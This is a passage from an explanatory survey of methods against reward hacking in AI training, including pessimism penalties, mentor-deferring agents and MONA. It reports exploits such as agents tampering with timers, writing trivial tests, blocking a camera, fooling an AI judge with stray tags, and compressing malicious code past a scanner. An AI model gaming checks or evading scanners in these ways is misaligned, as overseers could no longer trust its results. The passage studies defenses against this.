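In the example, the worst possible true reward function for a policy that always gives the new algorithm is the actual reward function with the values of the two novel answers swapped. The swapped function has the same average, variance and correlation with the proxy, so the method has to guard against it. For answers the reference policy never gives, the worst-case reward has no lower bound.

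Liu and colleagues recognize that this can be too conservative, and offer a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with unknown nonnegative weights. This rules out many far-fetched rewards. In the example of speeding up a program, a feature that records whether the program's output is correct would distinguish the exploit from the new algorithm, but someone would have to think to include it. When Liu and colleagues evaluated policies on features missing from training, the advantage of this version shrank.

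Their experiments used the same five settings. Both versions had better worst-case rewards than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, and competitive true rewards. They also found that the neural network the older method uses to estimate χ² was trained too little, so some policies still went where the reference policy never does. Training the network longer reduced the problem. In the RLHF setting, an ensemble of reward models improved only a little on the reference policy.

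### Choosing among samples: InferenceTimePessimism

The chi-squared penalty also works without further training of the language model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how to choose among answers that a model has already written. With Best-of-N, a larger N makes both good answers and exploits easier to find. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, has a separate setting β for the degree of caution:

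1. Draw N answers from the reference policy and score them.
2. Give each answer a weight of (score − *t*)/β, or zero if its score is below *t*. Choose the threshold *t* so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the answers and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted.

With enough samples, each answer's final probability is its reference probability times its weight. This is exactly the policy with the best trade-off between proxy reward and a chi-squared penalty of strength β. The weight grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the original three-answer example, each novel answer has a probability of about 0.5% at β = 0.01, 5% at 0.001 and 50% at 0.0001. As β falls, the probabilities of the new algorithm and the exploit rise without the sudden jump seen under the KL penalty, but they still rise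 together.

Like a quantilizer, the method does well with the laborious optimization. At the best setting, β = 0.0041, it gives this answer 97.6% of the time and each novel answer 1.2% of the time. Its mean true reward is 0.878, close to the quantilizer's 0.882 and well above the KL penalty's 0.78.

Huang and colleagues prove that with a well-chosen β, the loss compared with any other policy is at most a constant times √(*C*ε²), which matches the limit they prove for every such method. Here ε² is the proxy's average squared error under the reference policy, and *C* measures how poorly the reference policy covers the comparison policy. For a policy that always gives one answer, *C* is 1 divided by that answer's reference probability. In the example, ε² is 0.0001 × 2² = 0.0004. Compared with always giving the laborious optimization, the loss is at most a constant times 0.2. Compared with always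 giving the new algorithm, the bound is a constant times 2, which is already the whole range of true rewards, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee does not weaken as N grows, whereas the bound for Best-of-N contains a term √(*N*ε²) that increases with N.

Results on math and science questions matched the main prediction. Huang and colleagues tested Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a weak reward model, OASST, and a budget of 8,192 samples. Best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, Best-of-N gained 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism 12.4%. Across three tasks and four reward models, InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers had chosen the best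 β for each comparison. They suspect that tasks with only right and wrong answers favor Best-of-N, and that it would fall further behind where answers vary in quality.

InferenceTimePessimism is thus a good defense against a weak reward model. But despite its name, it doesn't estimate how uncertain a particular answer's score is. It uses only the reference policy's samples and their scores, so it is open to the criticism by Yu and colleagues.

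### Caution as the reverse of curiosity

Yu and colleagues take their measure of doubt from research on exploration. In that research, an agent trains a small network to predict the output of a fixed one, and receives a reward for reaching situations where the prediction is poor, since these are probably new. Yu and colleagues use the same prediction error as a penalty.

The fixed network consists of the first ten layers of the reward model, which turn a question and answer into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce these numbers for ordinary answers. The researchers took the training answers from the language model itself, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using up to 5,000 examples from GSM8K. No one needed to label them as right or wrong. The penalized score of an answer is

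proxy reward − λ × (squared distance between the predictor's numbers and the reward model's).

The system then draws N answers and returns the one with the highest penalized score. The extra computation is about as much as scoring the answers once more.

Yu and colleagues tested this with the OASST reward model on GSM8K, the harder math problems of MATH-500, and the difficult non-mathematical reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at N = 512.

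| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% as N grew. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model alone chose wrong answers almost every time at N = 512, and the penalty removed much of this damage.

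The middle column shows results for the penalty alone, which ignores the reward model's score and returns the most familiar-looking of the 512 answers. This does almost as well as the full method on GSM8K and better on the other two sets, so most of the gain comes from preferring familiar answers. The experiments show that caution rejects exploits, but they provide little evidence that it keeps good answers that look unusual.

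The paper's examples support this. For a question about laundry, the reward model ranked first among 1,000 answers a long, step-by-step solution whose result was wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th. For a question about rodents in a pet shop, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues explain that on easier problems the penalty works partly by removing badly formatted answers. In these tests, correct answers tend to look like the predictor's training examples. A correct solution that used an unusual method would probably also have a large prediction error.

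Their theorem rests on a similar assumption. In a simplified setting with linear rewards, it shows that caution beats Best-of-N and, as N grows, gets arbitrarily close, in relative terms, to the best available answer. But the setting assumes that the true reward depends only on familiar features of an answer, and that all of the reward model's errors come from unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar features can therefore only add error, which rules out any discovery whose value lies in something unfamiliar.

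Caution differs from simple rarity because what counts as familiar depends on the reward model's internal features. When Yu and colleagues replaced these features with the output of a random network, as in the original curiosity method, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A more accurate predictor also did slightly worse, because it could reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers too. The penalty therefore depends on how the predictor generalizes, and it might be small for some new answers, though not necessarily the good ones.

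Miao and colleagues found stronger evidence that the choice of features matters. Their reward model, InfoRM, is trained to compress each answer into a short summary that keeps only what helps predict human preferences. They measured how far the summaries of answers given after RLHF lay from those of answers given before it. Answers that GPT-4 had labeled as reward hacking were clear outliers, while normal answers stayed close to the earlier ones. The pattern held for four language models and 15 datasets, but did not appear inside a standard reward model.

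Training had changed the normal answers too, so this is the kind of separation a selective penalty needs. But those answers stayed near the old ones in the features that mattered, so they differed more in wording than in what made them good. GPT-4 also identified hacking by looking for common patterns, and may have missed unfamiliar exploits. When Miao and colleagues used the distance as a penalty, Llama2-7B beat a version with InfoRM and a KL penalty by 57.0% to 13.0% on helpfulness, but by only 30.0% to 24.2% on harmlessness.

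### Avoiding sharp peaks

Gradient regularization targets the sharpness of the proxy reward rather than unfamiliarity or disagreement. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that exploits are often sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in behavior makes the score collapse. For example, an AI judge might give a wrong answer a high score only if it contains a certain odd arrangement of brackets.

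Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, by following the gradient, the direction in which the average proxy reward rises fastest. Gradient regularization maximizes

average proxy reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²,

where γ is a positive number. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, but the slopes around a sharp peak are steep, so the penalty steers training toward broad ones. In practice, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes it again. The difference shows how to change the parameters to make the slope gentler. On one math task this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small next to the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

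The theoretical argument assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards. If two similar answers have very different proxy rewards, the proxy must therefore be wrong about at least one. Ackermann and colleagues prove that a policy on a broad peak rarely produces such pairs, so this source of error is small there. The proof covers simple policies with continuous actions, such as movements, and does not apply directly to language models.

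The experiments are encouraging. The table compares gradient regularization with a KL penalty on Qwen 2.5 models (0.5B means half a billion parameters). For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. For GSM8K, it shows accuracy.

| Task and source of the reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
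|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, checking program | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, checking program | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, AI judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, AI judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

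The AI judge was a 1.5B model that had the correct answers, yet the models trained without a penalty learned to exploit it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The length of the gradient rose as this hacking began. The checking program gave a much more reliable reward, and with it the KL penalty lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy by about 8 points while gradient regularization raised it by 4. This is this section's best evidence for selective caution, since gradient regularization helped with both a poor reward and a good one.

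A further experiment supports the idea that distance is not the main problem. Ackermann and colleagues used a KL penalty when training models to summarize online posts, but regularly replaced the reference policy with the current one. A 1B model's answers then won 78.1% of comparisons with the reference summaries, up from 62.2% when the reference policy was fixed. In theory, a weaker KL penalty could produce the same final policy as repeated replacement, but none of the weaker penalties tested did as well. In the later part of each round, the gradient became shorter and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers.

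The method still has no way to detect a broad peak in the wrong place. Ackermann and colleagues warn that if the proxy has such peaks, gradient regularization could even cause reward hacking, although they did not observe this. They also acknowledge that the true reward may be sharp in reasoning tasks. That could easily be true in the program-speeding example. Many slightly different ways of tampering with a timer all score 1, while a new algorithm may fail if one character is wrong, so a preference for broad peaks could favor the exploit.

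### What would separate the two novel answers

Suppose the doubt about the new algorithm's score is *g* and the doubt about the exploit's score is *e*. Both proxy rewards are 1, so the lower estimates are 1 − λ*g* and 1 − λ*e*. The system chooses the new algorithm if λ*g* is below 0.5, so that it beats the routine answer, and *g* is below *e*, so that it beats the exploit. If *e* is smaller than *g*, no value of λ makes the system choose the new algorithm, because any penalty weak enough for the new algorithm to beat the routine answer gives the exploit a higher score still.

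For caution, *g* could well be larger than *e*. The exploit might be an ordinary program with one extra line that stops the timer early, so the predictor could reproduce most of its features, while the new algorithm might look unusual throughout. With *g* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.1, the system returns the exploit at λ = 0.5 and the routine answer at λ = 10, but it doesn't return the new algorithm at any λ.

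An ensemble would need at least one member that does not treat the timer's reading as reliable, perhaps because it was trained on programs that people had timed on a separate machine. InfoRM would need human judgments that depend on whether the program really works. The linear version of the worst-case method would need a feature for correct output, and gradient regularization would need the exploit to be more fragile than the legitimate solution.

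A direct test would mix exploits with good but unusual answers, such as correct solutions that use rare approaches, and count how many of each a method keeps. None of the experiments described here included such a test. They measured average accuracy or average reward, which can rise a great deal when a method rejects exploits, even if it also rejects every good but unusual answer.

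## Letting a trusted judge decide about the unfamiliar

The methods so far can prefer the new algorithm to the broken timer only if something in the agent's data already distinguishes them. When nothing does, the agent can ask someone who knows more. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't find out which is which without trying one. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result here without a further assumption, such as a chance to start again, advance knowledge of what is safe, or a mentor to ask.

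A judge can help in several ways. A mentor who acts in the agent's place has to come up with a discovery, an overseer who approves steps before anyone sees their results has to foresee the discovery's value, and someone who compares results afterward only has to recognize that value.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an ideal agent that hands some of its decisions to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent considers a large set of world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. Every model starts with some weight, and the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predict well gain weight. At each step, the agent does the following:

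1. It ranks the world-models by weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1.
2. It calculates how much future reward each possible policy would earn in each of these models, and values the policy at the lowest result. It picks the policy with the highest such value, *Y*.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the value *X* of letting that mentor act in that world.
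4. It draws a positive random number *Z*, for example between 0 and 2. If *X* is greater than *Y* + *Z*, or if *Y* is zero, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the routine answer always earns 0.5. The agent gives a 60% probability to a world where the new algorithm always earns 1, and 40% to a world where it does irreparable damage and all later rewards are 0. At β = 0.95, both worlds count, so the worst-case value of the new algorithm is 0 and the agent's own policy is to give the routine answer. At β = 0.5, only the more probable world counts, so the agent uses the new algorithm without asking.

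Now suppose the agent with β = 0.95 is sure that the mentor would use the new algorithm. It draws the favorable world 60% of the time. When it does, *X* is 1, which exceeds 0.5 + *Z* a quarter of the time, so the agent defers with probability 15% at each step. Once the mentor has used the algorithm and earned 1, the agent can rule out the bad world and use the algorithm itself. But if the agent is sure that the mentor would give the routine answer, *X* never exceeds *Y*, so the agent never defers and never learns whether the algorithm works.

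Cohen and Hutter prove three main results, assuming that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models:

- With probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually comes at least arbitrarily close to the value of the mentor's.
- The probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.
- For any event that has never happened, within certain limits on its complexity, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time approaches zero as β approaches 1.

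The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the gains could be large in complex settings. They think a 99% pessimistic agent should be able to use any pattern that the evidence makes at least 99% certain, and that people often miss such patterns.

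The results about value and deferral give no rate, so they don't show how long the agent needs its mentor. They also compare the agent with the mentor starting from whatever situation the agent has reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has already entered Hell would pass, because the mentor could do no better from there. Protection against irreversible mistakes therefore has to come from the result about unprecedented events.

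### Precedent blocks good events too

The proof of that result uses a construction much like the one Cohen and colleagues later used against ordinary imitators. For any event *E* that has never happened, one of the world-models matches the true world until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Past data cannot favor either this model or the true one, so this model keeps a fixed fraction *c* of the true model's weight. If β is high enough to include it, any plan that immediately causes *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, defers to the mentor.

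If *w* is the true model's initial weight, the probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*cw*).

With *w* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.001, a 99% assurance requires a β of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would help, because the true model's weight would increase.

Designers don't need to describe *E* or even recognize it when it happens, which makes the theorem attractive as protection against disasters nobody has thought of. But the proof doesn't depend on *E* being bad. The first correct use of a new algorithm is as unprecedented as the first tampering with a timer, and a model in which the algorithm ends all reward fits the past equally well. Cohen and Hutter also show that, with the same high probability, causing an unprecedented event doesn't help the agent get reward, a corollary they call "Change is useless". At a very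 high β, therefore, only the mentor can introduce discoveries. After the mentor has used a new algorithm once, the agent has a precedent and may use the algorithm more consistently than the mentor does.

If the initial weights favor simple models, *c* is smaller for complicated events, so the bound is weaker for them. This still leaves little room for discoveries. A particular algorithm may take a long description, but its first use is also an instance of a simpler event, such as submitting a program unlike any earlier one, for which the bound is stronger.

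A more moderate β might be more selective. Cohen and Hutter discuss an agent whose operator types in its reward at a keyboard. In one world-model the reward is whatever number someone types, and in another it is how satisfied the operator is. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that includes both models would give this plan a low value, because the operator would be dissatisfied. Similarly, the broken timer would do badly if reward meant a satisfied user, while the new algorithm would do well under both models. This would require a β high enough to include the satisfaction model and low enough to exclude the model in which the new algorithm is a disaster. The theory gives no way to find such a β, and Cohen and Hutter say their own argument is informal and does not settle the matter.

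### How much help is enough?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent must ask a mentor for help. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the right action. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never sees the payoffs. It relies on local generalization, the assumption that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations.

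Even with this assumption, they prove that in the worst case an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the range of situations into sections, each with its own independently set safe action, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but the risks accumulate. With 1,000 sections and an average 0.025% chance of catastrophe per wrong guess, an agent that never asks makes about 50,000 wrong guesses in 100,000 rounds, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million. The number of sections in the proof grows faster than the number of questions, so the agent never asks about most of them.

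Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm for the case where the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. The algorithm mostly follows its best guess about that policy, but asks for help when the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. As the number of rounds grows, its total extra risk compared with the mentor falls to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks for help.

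The share of questions may fall very slowly. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the upper bound on this share is roughly proportional to *T* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound after a million rounds is 10% when *n* = 1, but 72% when *n* = 10. The actual share could be lower, but the bound gives little assurance that an agent in a complex environment would soon become independent.

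Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the result to tasks where the agent must also earn a high reward and its actions can permanently change what is possible later. They prove that the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both fall to zero. Unlike earlier results, this one covers infinitely many situations, so it doesn't depend on situations repeating exactly.

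In both papers the agent learns from the mentor's actions and not from rewards, so a faulty reward can't mislead it, but it also can't discover that something else would work better. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can approach the best possible reward even with an imperfect mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The result covers only a finite number of situations and hypotheses. It also again requires coverage, since the mentor must have some chance of finding the best action.

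### An imitator that asks for help

Developers could also keep the usual KL penalty and use a more careful imitator as the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues propose this because ordinary imitators leave some probability on actions the person would never take. Their imitator ranks its models of the person by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

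Suppose three models of a careful programmer remain.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine answer | 99% | 98% | 99.5% | 98% |
| New algorithm | 0.9% | 2% | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 1.55% |

An ordinary imitator that averaged the three models would give the exploit a probability of 0.05%, which reinforcement learning could then amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives it a probability of zero because, under one plausible model, the programmer would never do it.

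If α is small enough, then with high probability the true model of the person always remains in the set, and the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy's KL divergence from the person is therefore at most its KL divergence from the imitator, so a policy kept within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. Cohen and colleagues express the rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

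The need for help also declines, because the probability of asking at each step, cubed and added up over all steps, has a finite sum. If that sum were 1, for example, the probability of asking would exceed 10% on fewer than 1,000 steps.

The guarantee limits discoveries as strictly as it limits exploits. If the programmer would never write a certain algorithm, the KL penalty rules it out. Asking for help doesn't change this, because the programmer who takes over would not write the algorithm either. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that any KL penalty meant to prevent radically inhuman behavior could limit superhuman intelligence. They say their paper has "no roadmap to A+ performance", but they offer one to decently superhuman performance without catastrophe.

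Nobody had a practical version of this imitator when they wrote. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step toward one, but they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses about the person.

### Approving one step at a time

It is often easier to recognize a good plan than to come up with one. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, uses this to give the agent more freedom than a mentor's example would. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize

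reward for this step + expected reward from all later steps.

MONA replaces the second part with a judgment by an overseer:

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but it has to rely on the overseer's foresight.

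Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get a high reward. Suppose the agent first edits the script that times programs and then submits a program. Under ordinary training, the high score for the program also reinforces the earlier edit. Under MONA, the edit earns only the overseer's approval at the time the agent makes it. The overseer doesn't have to know that the edit is harmful, as long as the edit doesn't look useful.

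Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to make money by sending emails containing malicious code. A scanner catches the code, and developers penalize the agent in training when the scanner raises an alarm. An ordinary agent might learn to compress the code so the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the code does not look more useful to the overseer than leaving it uncompressed.

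MONA does not penalize unfamiliarity itself. If the new algorithm takes several unusual steps and the overseer can see the point of each, the agent can learn all of them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that MONA can go further than imitation and reach superhuman performance. But MONA doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about each step.

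### Trivial tests and a blocked camera

In their test-driven development experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, which another model scored from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. It then wrote a program, which was scored from 0 to 1 by how many of those tests it passed. The model was already good at these problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

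They trained the model with ten random seeds for each method and used the same scoring for both. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high scores in training but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the training scores were lower, but the programs did much better on the separate tests. The MONA agents also tried writing trivial tests during training, but the score for the later program did not reinforce this.

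In the second step of this task, the model could still use a single-step exploit by writing a program that looked up the expected output for each test. MONA does not prevent this, so developers have to combine MONA with better scoring of individual steps.

The camera experiment uses a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent earns 1 for doing so and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice.

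*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the MONA team's released data and adds new runs. The released runs used exact approval. Heath replaced it with a learned judge made of two models, one predicting how likely an action is to belong to the intended behavior and the other how likely it is to belong to the hack. The agent's reward was the difference between the two predictions.

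| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned judge, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With the learned judge, the agent mostly failed to do anything useful. Heath attributes this to too little training, since this run had only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The absence of hacking is weak evidence that the learned judge is safe, because an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has had little chance to discover the trick with two boxes.

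Farquhar and colleagues also varied the quality of the approval and the number of future steps the agent optimized over. Looking further ahead made hacking more likely. As they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, though, some number of steps gave good performance without hacking.

These experiments support MONA as a defense against exploits, but they don't measure how much it limits discovery. The exact approval in the camera task comes from a policy that already carries out the intended behavior, and the learned judge trains on known examples of the hack. Neither task contains a good solution that the overseer would fail to understand.

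Farquhar and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between an agent's capacity for "novel excellence" and the strength of the evidence that its actions will be beneficial. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time, because the possible harm was limited and developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitoring. They expect MONA to become more important when systems can learn exploits that people can't detect or correct.

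### Paying for the right comparisons

The camera and the timer are both cases in which a few errors spoil an otherwise useful reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use a judge to find and correct such errors. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
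2. Show a judge pairs of attempts, one by the new policy and one by a reference policy.
3. Ask which attempt in each pair is better.
4. Fit a correction to the original reward so that it agrees with the answers.

Many different corrections could fit the same answers, so the method favors some over others. It favors corrections close to zero for pairs of attempts that the original reward already ranks correctly. When the ranking is wrong, the method favors lowering the worse attempt's reward over raising the better one's, which suits exploits because the original reward overrates them. Both preferences are relaxed over time in case they are wrong.

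In the program-speeding example, training on the proxy might produce the new algorithm half the time and the exploit half the time. A judge who checks whether the programs work would prefer the new algorithm to the routine answer, and the routine answer to the exploit. The proxy already ranks the new algorithm above the routine answer, so its reward stays at about 1, but the exploit's reward has to fall below 0.5 to match the judge's ranking. The next policy can then give the new algorithm every time. This requires only two kinds of comparison and no general penalty on unfamiliar behavior. But the exploit has to run before the judge can reject it, so the method is suitable only where a trial does no lasting harm, as in a simulation.

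Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the same traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues used, with three random seeds each. It outperformed the reference policy in all four. By the end of training, it also matched or outperformed every other method, including training on the proxy with a penalty like the one Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. The methods that learned a reward from scratch generally needed more comparisons. PBRR still matched or outperformed all the other methods when the reference policy was random, which suggests that the reference is useful mainly as something to compare against, and the judge can prefer behavior that the reference policy would never produce.

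However, the judge in these experiments was simulated. It calculated its preferences from the true reward with some random noise, so it had no systematic blind spots. In the glucose task, performance eventually got worse when the researchers trained on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repairs, so the reward evidently still contained errors.

PBRR's new policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference once it stops changing between rounds, provided that the judge makes no mistakes, the comparisons cover everything the two policies do, and the judge compares attempts by how much they fall short of the best possible decisions. People may not compare attempts that way. A version of PBRR that explores more deliberately has a bound on its total loss during learning. That bound assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it does not cover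 the version in the experiments.

### What a judge can recognize

The main objection to all these methods is that a judge approves only what it can recognize as good. How much good behavior this rules out depends on when the judge decides. A professional Go player acting as a mentor would almost never have played AlphaGo's move 37, and an overseer approving each move would probably have rejected it as a mistake. But a judge comparing finished games would have seen that it helped AlphaGo win.

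A judge that waits for results approves more discoveries, but an exploit then has time to take effect and influence what the judge sees. Farquhar and colleagues say that with MONA, measured reward tends to rise and protection to weaken as approval depends more on actual outcomes. If the overseer waits for the final score and passes it back as approval, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

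An imperfect judge can still improve results. Suppose the agent proposes the new algorithm and the exploit equally often, and gives the routine answer whenever the judge rejects a proposal. The judge accepts a share *a* of the new algorithms and a share *b* of the exploits. An accepted algorithm is 0.5 better than the routine answer and an accepted exploit is 1.5 worse, so the judge improves the average result if *a* is more than three times *b*. A strict judge who accepts only 10% of the new algorithms but 1% of the exploits therefore helps, while one who accepts every new algorithm and 40% of the exploits makes the average result worse. Training makes the condition harder to meet over time, because it favors exploits that the judge accepts.

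Cohen and Hutter give a related reason for having the mentor act instead of watching for danger. A person may be very unlikely to cause a complicated disaster by accident, but may not recognize the steps toward one when an agent takes them. Having the mentor act therefore makes their agent safer, but it also means that any new idea has to come from the mentor.

Developers can also try to improve the judge. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting the agent explain a step before the overseer decides, or having a prediction market or a research team evaluate it. Each could help an overseer accept a good idea that looks strange at first. But an explanation also lets the agent argue for a bad step, which makes single-step hacking more likely. In a prediction market, traders betting on a program's measured speed would favor the broken timer as much as the new algorithm, unless someone had first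 arranged to measure the speed honestly.

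## Repairing the reward and leaving behavior free

If the designers of the system that speeds up programs measured speed accurately and checked each program's output, the exploit's proxy reward would fall from 1 to −1. A system that maximized this repaired reward with no penalty would always give the new algorithm and average a reward of 1. A system with a KL penalty at β = 0.1 would still give the new algorithm only about 1.5% of the time and average 0.507.

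The case against general pessimism is strongest when a check accepts all good work and nothing else. Designers distrust unfamiliar behavior because they don't know where the reward is wrong. With such a check, an answer's rarity adds no information about its value. A penalty on rarity may still keep training stable, but it no longer protects against exploits, and it holds back improvements.

### Training without a KL penalty

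Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from where it started, but a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may have to move very far, so the penalty is unnecessary. The system also replaces the learned reward model, which is prone to reward hacking, with a simple rule that scores an answer to a math problem 1 if it is equivalent to the known correct answer and −1 if it isn't. The paper presents these as separate decisions, but the rule-based reward makes dropping the penalty much safer.

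Ackermann and colleagues cite the 2025 reports on the models GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent work that also omits the penalty. The penalty is not a reliable substitute for a sound checker, since Li and colleagues found that with a leaky one, it can preserve exploits that training would otherwise have removed.

This system raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, from near 0% to 50%. DeepSeek had earlier trained the same model to 47%, using twice as many steps. These scores don't show how much removing the KL penalty contributed, because *DAPO* attributes its improvement over ordinary GRPO, from 30% to 50%, to other changes.

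One of those changes loosened a different restraint on unfamiliar behavior. Standard algorithms limit how far a round of training can raise a token's probability, usually to 20% above its previous value. Under this limit, a token with a probability of 0.9 can become almost certain, but one with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012. *DAPO* raised the limit to 28%, which kept the model's answers more varied. If every round raised a 1-in-10,000 token by the full amount, it would take 47 rounds to reach a probability of 50% under the old limit and 35 under the new one. Unlike a KL penalty, this limit resets each round, so it slows the spread of a rare behavior but doesn't cap it.

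The researchers also fixed two problems with the scoring. A program that compares mathematical formulas can make mistakes, so they had a language model rewrite the questions to have whole-number answers. For example, a question whose answer was a formula containing *a*, *b* and *c* would ask for *a* + *b* + *c* instead. Training also cut off answers that exceeded the length limit and scored them as failures, even when the reasoning was sound. Ignoring these answers raised the AIME score from 30% to 36%.

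### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematical proof is the clearest example of a check that works for very unfamiliar results. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

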